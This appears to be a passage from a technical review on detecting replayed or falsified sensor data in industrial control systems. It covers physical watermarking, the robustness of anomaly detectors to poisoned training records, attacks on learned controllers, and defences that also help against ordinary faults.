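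A 21-second loop of recorded sensor values repeats about 170 times an hour, and its noise repeats exactly, which almost never happens in readings from a real instrument. A program that searches for exact repeats could detect such a short recording, but not one that lasts longer than the attack.

Comparing readings with a model's predictions may not expose replayed readings either. In their survey *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, Liu, Mo and Johansson consider a detector that adds up the squared differences between the readings and a Kalman filter's predictions. The replayed readings came from the same plant, so they have the same statistics as real ones. In many systems, the filter soon adjusts to them and the alarm rate falls back to the false-alarm rate. In others, the differences keep growing and the detector is certain to sound an alarm. The outcome depends on the plant, the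 filter and the controller.

*A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) finds a similar problem in nonlinear systems, where the detector may react only right after the replay begins. Operators should therefore investigate a brief alarm even if it clears by itself.

### Watermarking the control action

Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, argue that passively checking the readings can fail against someone who knows the plant's model. Their alternative is for the defender to act on the plant and check its response. Mo and Sinopoli proposed the best-known method, called a physical watermark:

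control action = normal action + small random signal

The detector has a copy of the random signal and checks whether its effect appears in the measurements. Old readings contain the effects of old signals, so they do not match the current one.

Suppose a controller adds a watermark by randomly raising or lowering the air flow to an oxygen tank by a small amount every minute, which changes the oxygen reading by 0.05 mg/L in the same direction. Other fluctuations have a standard deviation of 0.2 mg/L and hide any single response. The detector multiplies each change in the reading by +1 if the controller raised the air flow and by −1 if it lowered it, then averages the results. The average approaches 0.05 mg/L if the readings are genuine and zero if they are replayed.

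After *n* minutes, the average has a random error of about 0.2/√*n*. With an alarm limit halfway between 0 and 0.05, the detector needs 256 minutes to reduce both missed replays and false alarms to about 2%. Mo and Sinopoli showed that the added control cost is proportional to the watermark's variance, so doubling the watermark's amplitude quadruples the added control cost.

| Effect of the watermark on the reading | Time needed | Added control cost |
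|---|---|---|
| 0.025 mg/L | 17 hours | One quarter |
| 0.05 mg/L | 4.3 hours | 1 (reference) |
| 0.10 mg/L | 1.1 hours | 4 times |

Watermarking can make control substantially worse. *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016) simulated a watermark that raised the control cost, a sum of squared deviations and squared control effort, by 40%. If both terms grew by the same proportion, typical deviations would be about 18% larger. Valves also wear faster when the watermark keeps them moving.

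Several methods reduce the loss of control performance that watermarking causes. Liu, Mo and Johansson describe watermarks that run only periodically, and others that avoid disturbing the plant by encoding the sensor signal and decoding it at the controller. In *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Goyal, Somarakis and colleagues (2022) design the watermark and the controller together to limit this loss. They demonstrate the method on a simplified chemical system with three tanks.

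Most watermarks require an accurate model of how the plant responds, although newer methods can learn the model during operation. The survey also cites work showing that the basic method fails against adversaries who understand the physical process.

*Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that falsified feedback is particularly difficult to detect when a learned policy has no plant model. Engineers can still add a watermark to the policy's output, but they need a separate model to calculate the expected response.

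### Learned detectors under attack

Falsified training records can also harm a learned detector. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested 11 detectors on records from the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore. According to *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025), the plant ran normally for seven days, then underwent 36 attacks over four days.

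Each detector learned from normal data only. Ozbek and colleagues then added attack records to that data as if they were normal, in amounts from 1% to 10% of its size. In other tests they added random noise to some of the normal records. The table shows the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct and has a maximum of 1.

| Detector | Clean training data | Lowest score in any test |
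|---|---|---|
| Recurrent autoencoder | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The recurrent autoencoder, the best detector on clean data, lost half its score when the added records amounted to only 1%. The score for principal component analysis hardly changed, so operators who doubt their plant's archive may be better off with a detector that scores lower on clean data. The comparison is limited because the recurrent autoencoder was scored on 30-reading windows and most of the others on single readings.

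This result matters for ordinary faults too, since unnoticed ones can enter the training data. In Ozbek and colleagues' tests, the random noise did little harm, but they caution against extending this finding to biased or long-lasting errors.

In another test on SWaT, *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) found that principal component analysis caught 53% of the attacked data, compared with 77% for a transformer-based detector. Principal component analysis tended to miss gradual, multi-stage attacks. On WADI, a related water-distribution testbed, three of the 15 attacks changed readings by less than one standard deviation of the normal process noise, which limits what any detector trained without labelled attacks can find.

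Pozdnyakov and colleagues also compared defences for their fault-diagnosis networks. The table gives the simple network's accuracy, with error sizes in standard deviations.

| Defence | Random errors of 0.015 | Chosen errors of 0.015 | Chosen errors of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Training on worst-case errors | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Rounding readings to fixed levels | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
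| Both together | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Worst-case training protected the network but made it less accurate when the errors were harmless. The combination looks best here, but it was much weaker against large errors chosen by a more thorough search. Hiding the network's internals gave little protection, since errors chosen without access to them still cut the undefended network's accuracy to 0.65.

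### Learned controllers under attack

Experiments on learned controllers are scarcer. Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, trained a controller that coordinates the turbines of a wind farm, together with an adversary that learned to mislead it through sensor errors. Training against the adversary changed the worst case from a 39% loss of power, relative to a baseline operating strategy, to a 7.9% gain. This result may not carry over to chemical plants.

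A controller designed from falsified records can fail even if its live readings are correct. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) explains that such a controller stabilizes the system the records describe, and that it can destabilize the real plant if the two differ enough.

No published experiment appears to have fed the same falsified readings to a learned controller and to a PI controller or MPC on an industrial process, so it is unknown whether learned controllers fare worse. *Process Resilience under Optimal Data Injection Attacks* (2025) says that data-driven control makes chemical processes more reliant on data integrity and calls for systematic studies.

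Theory does not settle whether a learned policy is more vulnerable to falsified values than a conventional controller. A PI loop has only one measurement to falsify, but its integral action shifts the controlled variable by the full amount of any constant error in that measurement. With a learned policy the shift may be smaller, but small errors in its many inputs can add up, as in the 25-input example. MPC also uses many measurements, so it could share this weakness.

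### Defences that also help against ordinary faults

| Defence | Against falsified values | Against ordinary faults |
|---|---|---|
| Independent measurement | Helps if it reaches the controller by a separate route | Helps if it does not share the fault |
| Physical balance | Helps unless all the falsified readings fit it | Helps if the faulty reading is part of it |
| Limits on single and total moves | Reduce the damage | Reduce the damage |
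| Watermark | Can reveal a replay | Can reveal a stuck reading, but rarely a bias |
| Authentication | Reveals values altered on the way | Does not help |
| Network separation | Makes access harder | Does not help |

Authentication attaches a code to each message to prove that it came from the right instrument and that nobody changed it. A probe that reads 1 mg/L too high still sends its wrong value with a valid code. Authentication also stops protecting a value once it reaches its destination. At Natanz, Stuxnet replaced the readings inside the controller, so authenticating the sensors' messages would not have prevented this. Langner argues that the emphasis on isolated networks, antivirus software and security updates after Stuxnet reflected a misunderstanding of how the attack worked.

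Two thermometers wired to the same input card protect against a failed thermometer but not against someone who controls the card. A separate display wired directly to one of the thermometers would help in both cases. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) combines three different sensors with active checks, but tests this only on a simulated cart that balances a pole.

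Limits on valve moves have to run on equipment that the attacker cannot change. At Natanz, Stuxnet took over a protection system, which is another reason to keep the automatic shutdown independent.

Some forms of fault tolerance make attacks harder to detect. *Fault Tolerance vs. Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* found that, on Tennessee Eastman data, masking suspect values kept operation stable but significantly reduced the share of attacks a detector caught. Plants can avoid this conflict by giving the controller the corrected value and the detector the original one.
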